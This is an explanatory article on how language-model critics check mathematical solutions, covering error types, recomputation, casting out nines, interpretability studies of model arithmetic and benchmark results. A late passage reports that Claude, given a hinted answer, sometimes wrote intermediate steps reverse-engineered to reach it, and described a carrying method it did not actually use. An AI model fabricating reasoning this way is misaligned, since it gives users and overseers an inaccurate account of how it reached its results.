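# Calculation errors that look right, and critics that recompute

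## Calculation errors and the two ways of checking a step

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, solve mathematical problems by writing out a solution step by step, and some of the steps are wrong. A *critic* is a language model that examines a written solution and reports whether it is wrong and where. Many mistakes can be found by reading the solution, such as using a number that isn't in the problem or answering a different question. An error in arithmetic or algebra can be harder to spot, because the line may have the right form and the result may be about the right size. Finding such an error requires redoing the calculation, so a critic that only reads it over may miss it.

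### Critics, their users, and steps

Early critics were aids for human evaluators. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticize summaries, to help the people judging them notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did something similar for program code. Their description still serves as a definition: a critic takes a question and an answer and writes text that points out errors in the answer. The contractors who reviewed the code could start from the critic's comments, delete the ones they thought were mistaken and add their own.

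A critic's verdict can also be used to train another model. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the critic receives the correct answer and a student model's solution that ends in a wrong answer. It lists each step that contains a genuine error, quotes the sentence containing the error, and describes what the student should have done instead.

Other systems use the verdict as a filter. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) uses a *process reward model*, a model trained to score each step of a solution for correctness, and lets the solving model build only on the highest-scoring steps. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, does not release an answer that gets an unfavourable review. A mistaken verdict does more harm in a filter than in a comment, because a person can ignore a comment that makes no sense,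 but nobody learns that a filter has dropped a good step.

A *step* is one numbered unit of a written solution, usually a sentence or a short paragraph, and a critic judges it given the steps before it. Papers differ in how they divide solutions into steps. *Learning to Check* (2024), which trains models to check grade-school word problems, starts a new numbered step at every line break. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions for testing critics, found that some models used line breaks constantly and others hardly at all. They removed every line break and had a language model insert new ones where one piece of reasoning ends and the next begins. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) uses a list of "key claims" and checks whether the problem and the claims already verified support each one. The division matters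 because a long step may contain an expression, a calculation and a conclusion, and the verdict "wrong" alone does not identify which of them failed.

### Slips and setup errors

Suppose a problem asks how many pens are in 37 boxes of 48. A solution contains the line 37 × 48 = 1,766, followed by "so there are 1,766 pens". Multiplying is correct, and both factors come from the problem. The only error is the product, which should be 1,776.

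*Learning to Check* sorts wrong steps into three types. In a goal error, the step tries to find the wrong quantity, which may be one the problem already states, one that can't be computed from the information so far, or one that is irrelevant to the answer. In a computational expression error, the goal is right but the expression doesn't match the problem. In a calculation error, as in the pens example, the goal and the expression are right but the result is wrong.

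The last two types matter most for the difference between reading and redoing. A *calculation slip* is a step that sets up the right expression but evaluates or rearranges it incorrectly. A *setup error* is a step that writes down the wrong expression for the problem, even if it evaluates that expression correctly. *Learning to Check* gives an example of a setup error. Maila is reading a 120-page book. She read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and she wants to read half of the rest tomorrow. The solution subtracts today's 24 pages from 120 to get 96, then halves that to get 48. Both calculations are correct, but the solution should also have subtracted yesterday's 12 pages, which would leave 84 pages and give an answer of 42.

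The critic in *Learning to Check* checks the goal first, then the expression, then the calculation, and stops at the first failure. In Maila's case, it stops at the expression and does not check the subtraction, because the correct value of an expression that should not be there is useless.

Slips also occur in algebra. The line (x − 3)² = x² − 6x − 9 has the wrong last sign, because the bracket multiplies out to x² − 6x + 9. The mistake is in the rearrangement, since the line doesn't calculate a single number.

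Papers differ on where to draw the line between a slip and a setup error, which matters when comparing their figures. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists nine types of error and defines a "calculation error" narrowly, as one in which only the right-hand side of the equation is wrong. Miscounting days, converting units incorrectly and writing a plus sign instead of a times sign are separate types, because each makes the left-hand side wrong. If the boxes had held four dozen pens, for example, a solution might have gone straight to 37 × 46 = 1,702. This resembles a slip, since four dozen is 48, but the multiplication as written is correct. Li and colleagues would class it as a unit conversion error, and by the definitions above it is a setup error.

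Other schemes are coarser. Zheng and colleagues grouped wrong calculations, wrong algebra and wrongly applied formulas as "mathematical errors", and did not ask their annotators to record error types because they thought the sorting intractable. The grading instructions in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which presents the evaluation platform MathArena, put calculation errors in the same class as logical fallacies, such as concluding that A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. PRMBench, a test set covered in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), groups its error types under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, none of which is specific to calculation.

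In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed label like "calculation error" is too broad for models to apply consistently. They instead had an algorithm group descriptions of real errors by similarity, which produced 39 categories. Calculation slips appear in several of them (algebraic manipulation, equation solving, simplification and least common multiples), while a wrong equation setup has its own category.

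People also have trouble with the label. The text of *Learning to Check* lists calculation errors as the most common kind, at about 61%, among the errors found by a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. The accompanying table puts that share, 329 of 541 cases, under "Formula" and only 81 cases under "Calculate". The text goes on to describe models that build the wrong expression, so the table is almost certainly right. A reader who relied on the text's figure would think calculation errors were about four times as common in that sample as they were.

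### Reading a step over and doing it again

*Re-reading* means judging a step from its text, without deriving its result again. *Recomputation* means deriving the result again, by any method, and comparing it with the written result.

In the pens example, a critic that re-reads the line finds nothing out of place and passes the step. The line uses the same figures as the problem, 37 boxes and 48 pens per box, and multiplying them is the right operation. The result, 1,766, is a plausible size because it is somewhat below 40 × 50 = 2,000. It ends in 6, as it should, because 7 × 8 = 56. The next sentence repeats 1,766, so the text is consistent.

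A recomputing critic works out the product without using 1,766, for instance as 37 × 50 − 37 × 2 = 1,850 − 74 = 1,776. It then compares the two numbers and flags the step because they differ. It can also supply the correct value.

The squared bracket is a similar case. A critic that only reads the step sees the three expected terms in x² − 6x − 9. The middle term is correct and 9 is the square of 3, so the critic can easily miss the wrong minus sign in a line with several others. A critic that recomputes the step multiplies out (x − 3)(x − 3) = x² − 3x − 3x + 9 and finds +9 where the solution has −9.

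A critique does not always make clear which of the two checks the critic did. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) prints a real case in which a solution simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59. The critic, the small open model Qwen3-8B, wrote a paragraph that looked like a check, but it approved the step after copying the wrong result from the solution instead of recomputing it.

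Instructions to critics often don't specify whether to check a step by reading it or by recalculating it. The critic in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* reads numbered segments in order and decides whether each step is correct given everything before it, which it could do either way. Other systems specify the method. *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration* (2026) has an "ArithmeticChecker" that is instructed to recalculate sums, products and ratios, and a separate "GeneralCritic" that looks for logical gaps and overlooked cases.

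The clearest comparison is in the prompts of Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, who give three verifiers three different jobs:

- One recalculates the core steps in a scratchpad and then compares its logic with the solution.
- Another goes through the solution step by step, on the assumption that there is an error somewhere, and stops at the first fault.
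- The last never sees the solution. It gets the problem and the claimed final answer, solves the problem from scratch and compares answers.

The label on that last prompt includes the words "Breaks Reading Anchor", presumably because a critic that reads the worked solution might be swayed by it. *Re-solving* means recomputing a whole problem from its statement in this way, without using the solution under review. With the pens, it would produce 1,776 and show that 1,766 is wrong. In a longer problem, it would reveal a wrong final answer but not which line contains the error.

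A critic can recompute a step in several ways. *Learning to Check* has its critic run the operation backwards, so that 17 − 9 = 8 confirms 8 + 9 = 17. In the pens example, dividing the claimed product, 1,766, by 48 gives 36 with 38 left over instead of exactly 37. A *tool-augmented critic* can run code, a calculator or a computer algebra system (software that manipulates formulas exactly) and use the output in its verdict. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* sends exact computations to a separate toolbox. The step verifier in *Solver Agent* has its own tools and, where it can, tries to reach the result by another route so that it doesn't rely on the computation it is checking. None of these methods helps if the expression itself is wrong. If the solution had added boxes to pens and written 37 + 48 = 85, recomputing that step would confirm it.

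### Casting out nines

Checks that calculate less than the full result are far older than computers. The earliest surviving account of casting out nines to check arithmetic is in the *Mahasiddhanta*, an Indian treatise written by Aryabhata II around 950. The method replaces each number with its remainder after division by nine, repeats the calculation with the remainders, and checks that the result leaves the same remainder as the original answer. The remainders are easy to find because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits.

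The digits of 37 add up to 10, which leaves 1. Those of 48 add up to 12, which leaves 3. Since 1 × 3 = 3, the product must leave 3. But the digits of 1,766 add up to 20, which leaves 2, so the line is wrong, and nobody had to multiply 37 by 48 to find out. (For 1,776 the digit sum is 21, which leaves 3.)

A mismatch proves an error, but a match is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because about one wrong number in nine has the right remainder by chance. For example, the check would have passed 1,767, which swaps the last two digits of the correct answer, 1,776. Comparing last digits is a similar check, since the last digit of a number is its remainder on division by ten. It misses the error in 1,766 because that number is off by ten. In algebra, a similar check is to substitute a number for x. At x = 3, the squared bracket is 0, but x² − 6x − 9 is −18.

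### Detection, false alarms and the first error

A critic's *detection rate* is the share of wrong steps or solutions that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of correct steps or solutions that it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a critic that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. When most steps are correct, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than detected errors. For example, if 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong, a critic with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% flags 40 wrong steps and 95 correct ones, so fewer than a third of the steps it flags are wrong.

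False alarms need to be defined carefully. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate critiques for invented bugs and for nitpicks. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* instructs the critic not to flag attempts the student later abandons, unnecessarily long routes, or sloppy notation that doesn't affect the mathematics.

Noticing that a solution is wrong is also a different task from locating the error, and Li and colleagues test the two separately. In the task that Zheng and colleagues set, the critic must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. They ask only for the earliest because steps that follow an error are hard to judge. If the shop goes on to sell 300 pens and the solution calculates that 1,766 − 300 = 1,466 are left, the subtraction is correct, but the result is wrong because 1,766 was already wrong.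 Annotators could argue for either verdict on that step, but they would probably not disagree about the step that introduced the error.

Zheng and colleagues then combine two accuracies into one score, F1 = 2ac / (a + c), where *a* is the share of wrong solutions in which the critic names the right step, and *c* is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, which is one minus the false alarm rate for whole solutions. If *a* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the score is 0.72. A critic that accepts everything or rejects everything scores zero. The detection rate can be higher than *a*, because it also counts wrong solutions in which the critic flags the wrong step.

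Papers use different names for these quantities. Zhou and colleagues call a missed error a false acceptance and a false alarm a false rejection. They describe critics prone to false acceptances as under-critical and critics prone to false rejections as over-critical. Their "true positive" is a correct solution that the critic accepts, so their true positive rate is *c*. A reader used to medical tests, where a positive result means that something is wrong, would mistake this rate for the detection rate.

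## Why slips look right and why reading over them misses them

Language models can add and multiply without writing out any working, using methods they learned from text during training. These methods differ from the ones children learn at school, which helps explain why a model's wrong answer often differs from the right one in just one digit.

### Addition inside a language model

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, digits or short numbers. Each token passes through *layers*, usually a few dozen, and every layer updates a long list of numbers that represents the token and its context. After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token and normally writes one with a high score. After "226 − 68 =", 158 should get the highest score.

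Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J that raise the score of the right answer. They found that *neurons*, small units inside a layer that are active for some inputs and not for others, do much of the calculation. One neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to simpler patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron has to pick out an answer such as 158, because many neurons each raise its score a little and together make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

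In a test of the idea, disabling all the neurons that follow one kind of rule lowered accuracy on the calculations to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The loss was only partial, mainly because several unrelated rules support each answer.

They also compared 50 calculations that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more of these neurons applied to the calculations it got wrong, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. That makes it easier for the model to choose another number that fits many of the same rules. Like the right answer to 226 − 68, which is 158, the wrong answer 168 lies between 150 and 180 and ends in 8.

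Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mixture of methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out the last digit exactly, and combines their results to get 95. The researchers could disrupt one path and leave the other mostly intact. When they suppressed the part of the model's internal state that represents a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was 8, as it would be for 9 + 9. This pattern did not always hold, since suppressing the part for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

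Anthropic traced how a model adds, not how it multiplies, but the pens example from the previous section shows how a similar fault would affect multiplication. Suppose a model works out 37 × 48 by combining a rough size with an exact last digit, which is 6. It then uses the size estimate to choose among 1,756, 1,766, 1,776 and 1,786. An estimate of 1,768 is less than half a percent too low, but it leads the model to choose 1,766 instead of 1,776. The wrong answer still has the right last digit and roughly the right size, which makes the error easier to miss on a re-reading.

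Other researchers have described the same kind of calculation geometrically. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) examines how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. It reports that all three models represent a number as a point on a helix, a shape that climbs steadily as it circles. They add by a "Clock" method, which resembles counting hours round a clock face. *A geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model that runs several such clocks in parallel, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. To add 6 and 8 on the clock with period 5, the model adds the remainders 1 and 3 to get 4, which is also the remainder when 14 is divided by 5.

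Casting out nines uses the same arithmetic and has the same weakness, which is that different numbers can leave the same remainders. For example, 14, 24 and 34 leave the same remainders when divided by 2, 5 and 10, so these remainders determine only the last digit, and the model needs something else to get the size right. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic features but argue that they are only part of the mechanism.

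### How a carry goes wrong

Longer sums involve carries, which are awkward for a language model because it writes the leftmost digit first. People adding on paper start on the right, so they know each carry by the time they need it, but a model has to anticipate the carry from columns it has not yet written.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the *carry potential*, and then rounds it down to a whole number. If r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, the carry potential is

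Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

and the correct carry is Φ rounded down. In their model, the network works with Φ + ε, where ε is random noise with an average of zero.

In the sum 123 + 392 + 184 = 699, the hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens to 19 and the units to 9. The carry into the hundreds is Φ = 1.9 + 0.09 = 1.99, rounded down to 1, so the hundreds digit is 6. But if noise raises the model's estimate of Φ from 1.99 to 2.01, the carry becomes 2 and the model writes 799. The same noise would not change the carry if Φ were 1.5. Errors should therefore be most common when Φ is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found this pattern, with an error rate that follows a repeating bathtub shape, high near whole numbers and low between them.

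*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) gives a related explanation, that models look only one digit ahead to predict a carry. In the example, the tens column alone gives a potential of 1.9, so whether the carry is 1 or 2 depends on the units column, two digits away. The models in that study failed when carries cascaded like this, regardless of model size or how the model split numbers into tokens.

A carry error could also have produced the 1,766 pens. A common way to multiply 37 by 48 is to add 37 × 40 = 1,480 and 37 × 8 = 296. In the second product, 7 × 8 = 56 puts a 6 in the units and carries 5, so the tens are 3 × 8 + 5 = 29. Carrying 4 instead makes the tens 28 and the product 286, and 1,480 + 286 = 1,766.

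*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes slips to imprecise *attention* rather than to the method of calculation. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. A long calculation contains many similar tokens, and the model fails to single out the right ones. A formula for the error rate based on this hypothesis fitted the errors of DeepSeek R1 and of Google's Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro in several tasks, including some in which the prompt spelled out the algorithm. Errors in those tasks are hard to explain if the only problem is that models lack a proper algorithm. The two explanations are compatible, however, and the paper also found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic.

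The words around a wrong number give little sign of how the model computed it. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, but it had used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the sums. A solution can therefore describe a correct method fluently and still contain a number that came from a less reliable one.

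### Correct values that never reach the page

A model that writes a wrong result may still have computed something close to the right one. Researchers test for this with a *probe*, a small program trained to read one quantity from a model's internal state.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, applied probes to Gemma 2 2B as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. They chose 800 sums so that the model got half of them wrong, and focused on the hundreds digit. In the later layers, the best probes predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. Other probes predicted the *correct* digit with over 90% accuracy, which would be impossible if the model's internal state contained only the wrong answer when the model was wrong.

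Sun, Stolfo and Sachan checked whether the probe might be doing the addition itself, since the state also contains the two numbers to add. Probes trained on layer 5 read most digits of the two numbers almost perfectly, so a probe that could add would have had all it needed there. But the correct result became readable only in much later layers. Even so, the researchers think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result than that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer.

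Similarly, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that in 56.8% of the wrong answers for one arithmetic operation, a probe found the correct result somewhere inside the model. Some layers of Llama 3.2 3B tended to turn a correct result from the previous layer into a wrong one, and deleting one of the worst of these layers cut division errors by 27% to 64%. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern outside arithmetic, in a task where the model had to choose among competing values. When it chose wrongly, a probe on the last layer could still identify the right value 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

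These signals can help catch slips as they happen. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan built detectors that either compared what the model was about to write with what it should write, or predicted directly whether it was right. These detectors distinguished right answers from wrong ones with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers also used such a detector on word problems that needed only addition, and prompted the model again at the steps it flagged. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and spoiled none of the right ones. Wen and colleagues decoded the column sum and the carry potential separately, checked them against the digit the model had chosen, and recovered many of the lost digits.

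A critic that works from the written solution has no access to any of this. Once the solver has written 1,766, the page contains no trace of a competing 1,776. The critic has to produce the right value itself and then use it in its verdict.

### The Validation Gap experiments

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models do use it. They tested four small models: Qwen-2.5-1.5B, its mathematics-specialized version Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B, and Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters).

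The problems were very easy. In one, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, and the question is how many she has now. A two-sentence solution states that 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples. The prompt asks whether this reasoning contains a mistake and ends just before the verdict, so the model has to answer "valid", "invalid" or an equivalent as its next word, without writing out any working.

Each problem added two single digits and had a two-digit sum. To create an error, the experimenters replaced the correct result with another number from 10 to 19. They changed it either in the equation, which gives "5 + 8 = 16" followed by 13 apples, or in the final sentence, which gives "5 + 8 = 13" followed by 16 apples. For each type of error, they used eight templates with different wording and generated 6,000 pairs of prompts from each template, matching a wrong solution with its correct version.

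A model got credit for a pair of solutions only if it rejected the wrong one and accepted the right one. A model that always answered "valid" would therefore score zero, and one that guessed at random would score about 25%.

They then put the *same* wrong number in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples." The table gives the average percentage of pairs each model judged correctly.

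| Model | Wrong in the equation only | Wrong in the final sentence only | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

The mathematical Qwen model has the best scores in the first two columns and the worst in the third. It could notice when two numbers differed but almost never noticed when both were wrong, so the first two columns alone would overstate how much its extra training in mathematics helped it check small sums. The scores are averages, and results vary a lot between templates, especially for Phi-3-Mini, which has a standard deviation of about 27 points in the first two columns.

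Real slips usually resemble the third column, as in the pens example, where the next sentence repeats 1,766. *Variation in Verification* (2025), a study of models as verifiers, makes the same distinction in its grading instructions, which count an answer with wrong mathematics as consistent as long as it does not contradict itself. A test set that introduces errors by changing a single number and leaving the rest of the solution alone can therefore make a critic look much better at arithmetic than it is.

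### Consistency heads

Bertolazzi and colleagues used a technique based on *activation patching* to find out how the models reached their verdicts. In the simplest form of activation patching, an experimenter runs a model on a solution with an error and saves the internal values of one component. The experimenter then runs the model on the correct solution, with the saved values in place of that component's own. If the verdict moves from "valid" towards "invalid", the component helps to detect the error. If the verdict doesn't change, the component probably plays no part.

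A model has too many connections to test them all this way, so they used a faster method that estimates the effect of every connection at once. For each template, between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the model's preference between the two verdicts almost exactly. Most of these connections were in the middle layers, at the point where the model reads the number in the final sentence.

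Many of the important components there were *attention heads*, which pass information from earlier tokens to a later one. A head's attention scores show which earlier tokens it draws on most. Some heads had high scores when the digits in the final sentence matched those in the equation. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these *consistency heads*. They also found heads that scored high when the digits differed.

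One consistency head is in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model that splits numbers into single digits. Every result in the experiment lies between 10 and 19, so the first digit is always 1 and only the second can differ. When "5 + 8 = 16" is followed by 13 apples, the head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. When both numbers are 16, it links both pairs of digits, just as it does when both are 13, so its output can't distinguish a correct solution from a wrong one that repeats its error.

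If the verdict depends on these heads, changing them should change the verdict. The researchers ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with 16 in both places, but replaced the attention scores of six consistency heads with those from a solution in which only the equation was wrong. Accuracy improved substantially, and changing two to six heads also produced significant gains in the other three models. For comparison, they changed the same number of randomly chosen heads. The result is a little weaker because they multiplied the substituted scores by a factor between 3.1 and 3.4, so the experiment shows the effect of an exaggerated mismatch.

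### Why the order of the layers matters

All four models got the sum right every time when they had to complete the equation themselves, so an inability to add doesn't explain their failure. Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that the models compute the sum too late for it to affect the check.

Information moves through a model's layers in one direction, so a head in layer 12 can use only what the first 11 layers have produced for the current token or earlier ones. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, the consistency heads that the researchers changed are in layers 12 and 13. The connections that compute the sum are mostly in higher layers, and probes could read the correct result only there. Similarly, Nikankin and colleagues had found that a probe could not reliably read the answer to a calculation in Llama3-8B before layer 16 of 32. A model like Qwen therefore compares 16 with 16 and finds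 a match before it has worked out the correct result, 13.

The researchers tested this explanation by giving the lower layers early access to the result. They took the internal state of Qwen-2.5-1.5B in layer 22, at the first digit of the equation's result, and added it to the state in layer 1 at the second digit. A model's state at one token is used to predict the next, so after "5 + 8 = 1" the higher layers contain the digit that should follow, 3. The intervention supplies this information at the second digit, where the solution has a 6.

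The reported improvement is about 81%, presumably in percentage points, which would raise the score from 12% to about 93%. Accuracy on solutions with an error only in the equation did not fall much, so the added information did not seem to overwrite what was already there. The same kind of intervention produced large gains in Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, with layer 22 again added to layer 1, and in Phi-3-Mini, with layer 24 added to layer 1. Adding layer 16 to layer 2 in Llama-3.2-3B helped only modestly, which Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of their method.

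Phi-3-Mini is the only one of the four models in which probes could read the correct sum to a significant extent in the middle layers, and it is also the best at detecting repeated errors. This fits the theory that timing matters. But it still failed on 59% of the pairs, so having the sum available by the middle layers is not enough. The model also has to compare that sum with the number on the page, and training may have done little to encourage this because comparing two written numbers usually works.

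### From small models to large critics

The experiments are evidence that four small language models, when asked for an immediate verdict, check one kind of sum by looking for matching numbers. They don't establish that language models in general check arithmetic this way. There appears to be no published replication on larger models, or on *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

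Larger models might do better. They might complete an easy sum in earlier layers, as Phi-3-Mini partly does, or have learned to compare the sum with the written result. But the test uses sums as easy as 5 + 8, so it could understate the problem for realistic slips. A model may not be able to work out a product like 37 × 48 without writing something down, and then none of its layers contains a correct value to compare with the written 1,766.

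Experiments that intervene on very large models are also expensive. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) investigates sign errors, such as turning +9 into −9, by disabling, replacing and adjusting components in five models. Because of the cost, it did not intervene on Mistral's 675-billion-parameter model and only recorded 51 sign errors that the model made when calculating determinants.

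A *circuit*, the small set of connections that seems to do a task, may tell us less about a model's mistakes than about its successes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested several published circuits and circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in a task where it had to choose the right one of two names. The circuits agreed with the full model on at least 97% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues derived their circuits from pairs that the models had judged correctly, so these circuits are better evidence of how a check succeeds than of how it fails. The case that consistency heads cause failures rests more on the scores for repeated errors and on the two interventions, which used solutions that the models had misjudged.

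The biggest difference from a modern critic is probably that the verdict is immediate. When a model writes a result, the result becomes a new token and passes through all the layers, starting from the bottom. Writing "5 + 8 = 13" before giving a verdict therefore has much the same effect as adding layer 22 to layer 1, since it gives the lower layers a correct number to compare with the 16 in the solution. A critic that works this way could catch the error even if it relied entirely on consistency heads.

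That only helps if the critic calculates the number itself. The Qwen3-8B critic that approved x + 44 in the previous section had room to recalculate, but copied the wrong result from the solution. Anthropic observed a related fault in Claude. When given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that led to the hinted answer. The result already written in a solution could act as such a hint for a critic.

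## How often critics catch calculation errors

In an early test that separated errors by type, GPT-4 missed almost a third of the wrong calculations planted in school word problems but noticed nearly all the other mistakes. In some later tests, calculation errors were not the hardest to catch. Their ranking depends on what the other errors are, and on whether the critic only has to notice an error or also has to name its type.

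### Nine types of planted error

For a 2024 test, Li and colleagues took correct solutions from two standard collections of problems, GSM8K and MathQA, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one so that one step contained one type of error. Their test set, EIC-Math, has 1,800 wrong solutions, 200 for each of nine error types.

GPT-4 could change only the result of a step when it planted a calculation error. In one example, Tony's three trips to a store take 168 minutes, and the solution gives the average as 168 / 3 = 55 minutes instead of 56. If other steps followed the altered one, GPT-4 carried the wrong value into them. One solution halves 48 to get 12, then adds 48 + 12 = 60. The later steps are consistent with the mistake, so a critic has to redo the calculation to find it. The same was true in the Validation Gap test that the small models usually failed.

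Six models had to say whether a solution contained an error, find the first wrong step, name the type of error, and correct the solution. In the last three tasks, the models also had to say whether there was an error. The table shows the percentage of solutions each model judged to be wrong, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Calculation errors | All nine types |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.1 | 93.7 |
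| GLM-4 | 46.8 | 85.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6 | 54.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 12.8 | 35.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 26.5 | 28.5 |
| Average | 43.0 | 60.5 |

Calculation errors had the lowest average detection rate of the nine types, followed by unit conversion errors at 53.5%. GPT-4 detected at least 93% of the errors in each of the eight types other than calculation errors.

A careful reader can see many of the other errors. One solution converts two hours into 100 minutes, as if an hour had 50 minutes, and another calculates an average by adding 168 and 3. A critic can reject both without doing any arithmetic, but has to do the division to see that 168 / 3 = 55 is wrong.

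The rates can overstate a critic's skill, because every solution in the main test is wrong and a critic that always objects would score 100%. LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, almost matched GPT-4 on calculation errors, but probably not because it was good at checking them. When it had to correct the GSM8K solutions, it declared 87% of them wrong and reached the right answer in only 7%.

Li and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. The open models accepted almost everything when asked only for a verdict, and rejected most solutions when warned that there might be errors. The scores are averages over all error types, so they don't give a false alarm rate to set beside GPT-4's 68.1%.

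However, the gap between types of error is better evidence than the detection rates themselves, because a general readiness to object would raise the rate for every type and so can't explain the gap.

The errors may also differ from the ones models make when they solve problems, because GPT-4 planted them. Human evaluators checked 180 of the solutions and found that 92.5% followed the rules for their error type. This shows that the errors are labeled correctly, but not that they are realistic. Li and colleagues also had GLM-4 plant 300 errors of three types, including calculation errors, and reached similar conclusions.

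How often the models caught a calculation error depended little on its position or on the length of the solution, which ranged from two to nine steps. But the closed models did better when the solution stopped at the wrong step. Li and colleagues suggest that the steps after an error may confuse a critic.

### Noticing an error and naming its type

In EIC-Math, calculation errors rank differently depending on the task. When models had to name the type of error, they were right on 31.2% of calculation errors on average, compared with 21.5% of errors overall, and only invented facts scored higher. In the task of finding the first wrong step, calculation errors had the lowest score, at 20.3%, compared with 33.7% overall.

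One reason is that models often use "calculation error" as a default label. GPT-3.5, for example, gave that label to 145 of the GSM8K errors in which the solution used the wrong operation, and labelled only 31 of them correctly. A model that does this is marked correct whenever the error is a calculation error, even if it hasn't checked the calculation.

*ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProJudgeBench, a test set of 2,400 solutions to problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, some with images. Ten models wrote most of the solutions, so the errors occurred naturally. Human experts labelled each of about 50,000 steps as right or wrong and gave each wrong step one of seven error types.

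Two of those types are calculation errors. A numerical error is a mistake in arithmetic, and a symbolic error is a mistake in algebra, such as expanding a bracket incorrectly. The table shows how often four of the models named each type correctly, in percent.

| Model | Reasoning errors | Numerical errors | Symbolic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.9 | 40.9 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 40.1 | 39.9 | 30.7 |
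| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.7 | 30.2 | 5.7 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 18.0 | 27.1 | 8.3 |

These figures measure how often critics name the type of error correctly, not how often they detect an error. A critic that rejects x² − 6x − 9 but calls the wrong sign a reasoning error gets no credit for the type, just like a critic that accepts the line. Every model in the study scored lower on symbolic errors than on numerical ones, which may be because algebra slips are harder to notice or because critics are more likely to put them in another category. Either way, a single figure for "calculation errors" can hide a large difference between arithmetic and algebra.

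The comparison with reasoning errors is less consistent. GPT-4o and Gemini did better on reasoning errors than on arithmetic errors, Qwen did about equally well on both, and InternVL did better on arithmetic. The critics also had more help than usual, since they received the correct final answer and instructions to solve the problem before judging the solution.

GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 85.1% of steps across all error types. Only about 22% of the steps are wrong, so a critic that approved every step would be right about 78% of the time. Both Gemini models scored below that, at around 72.5%.

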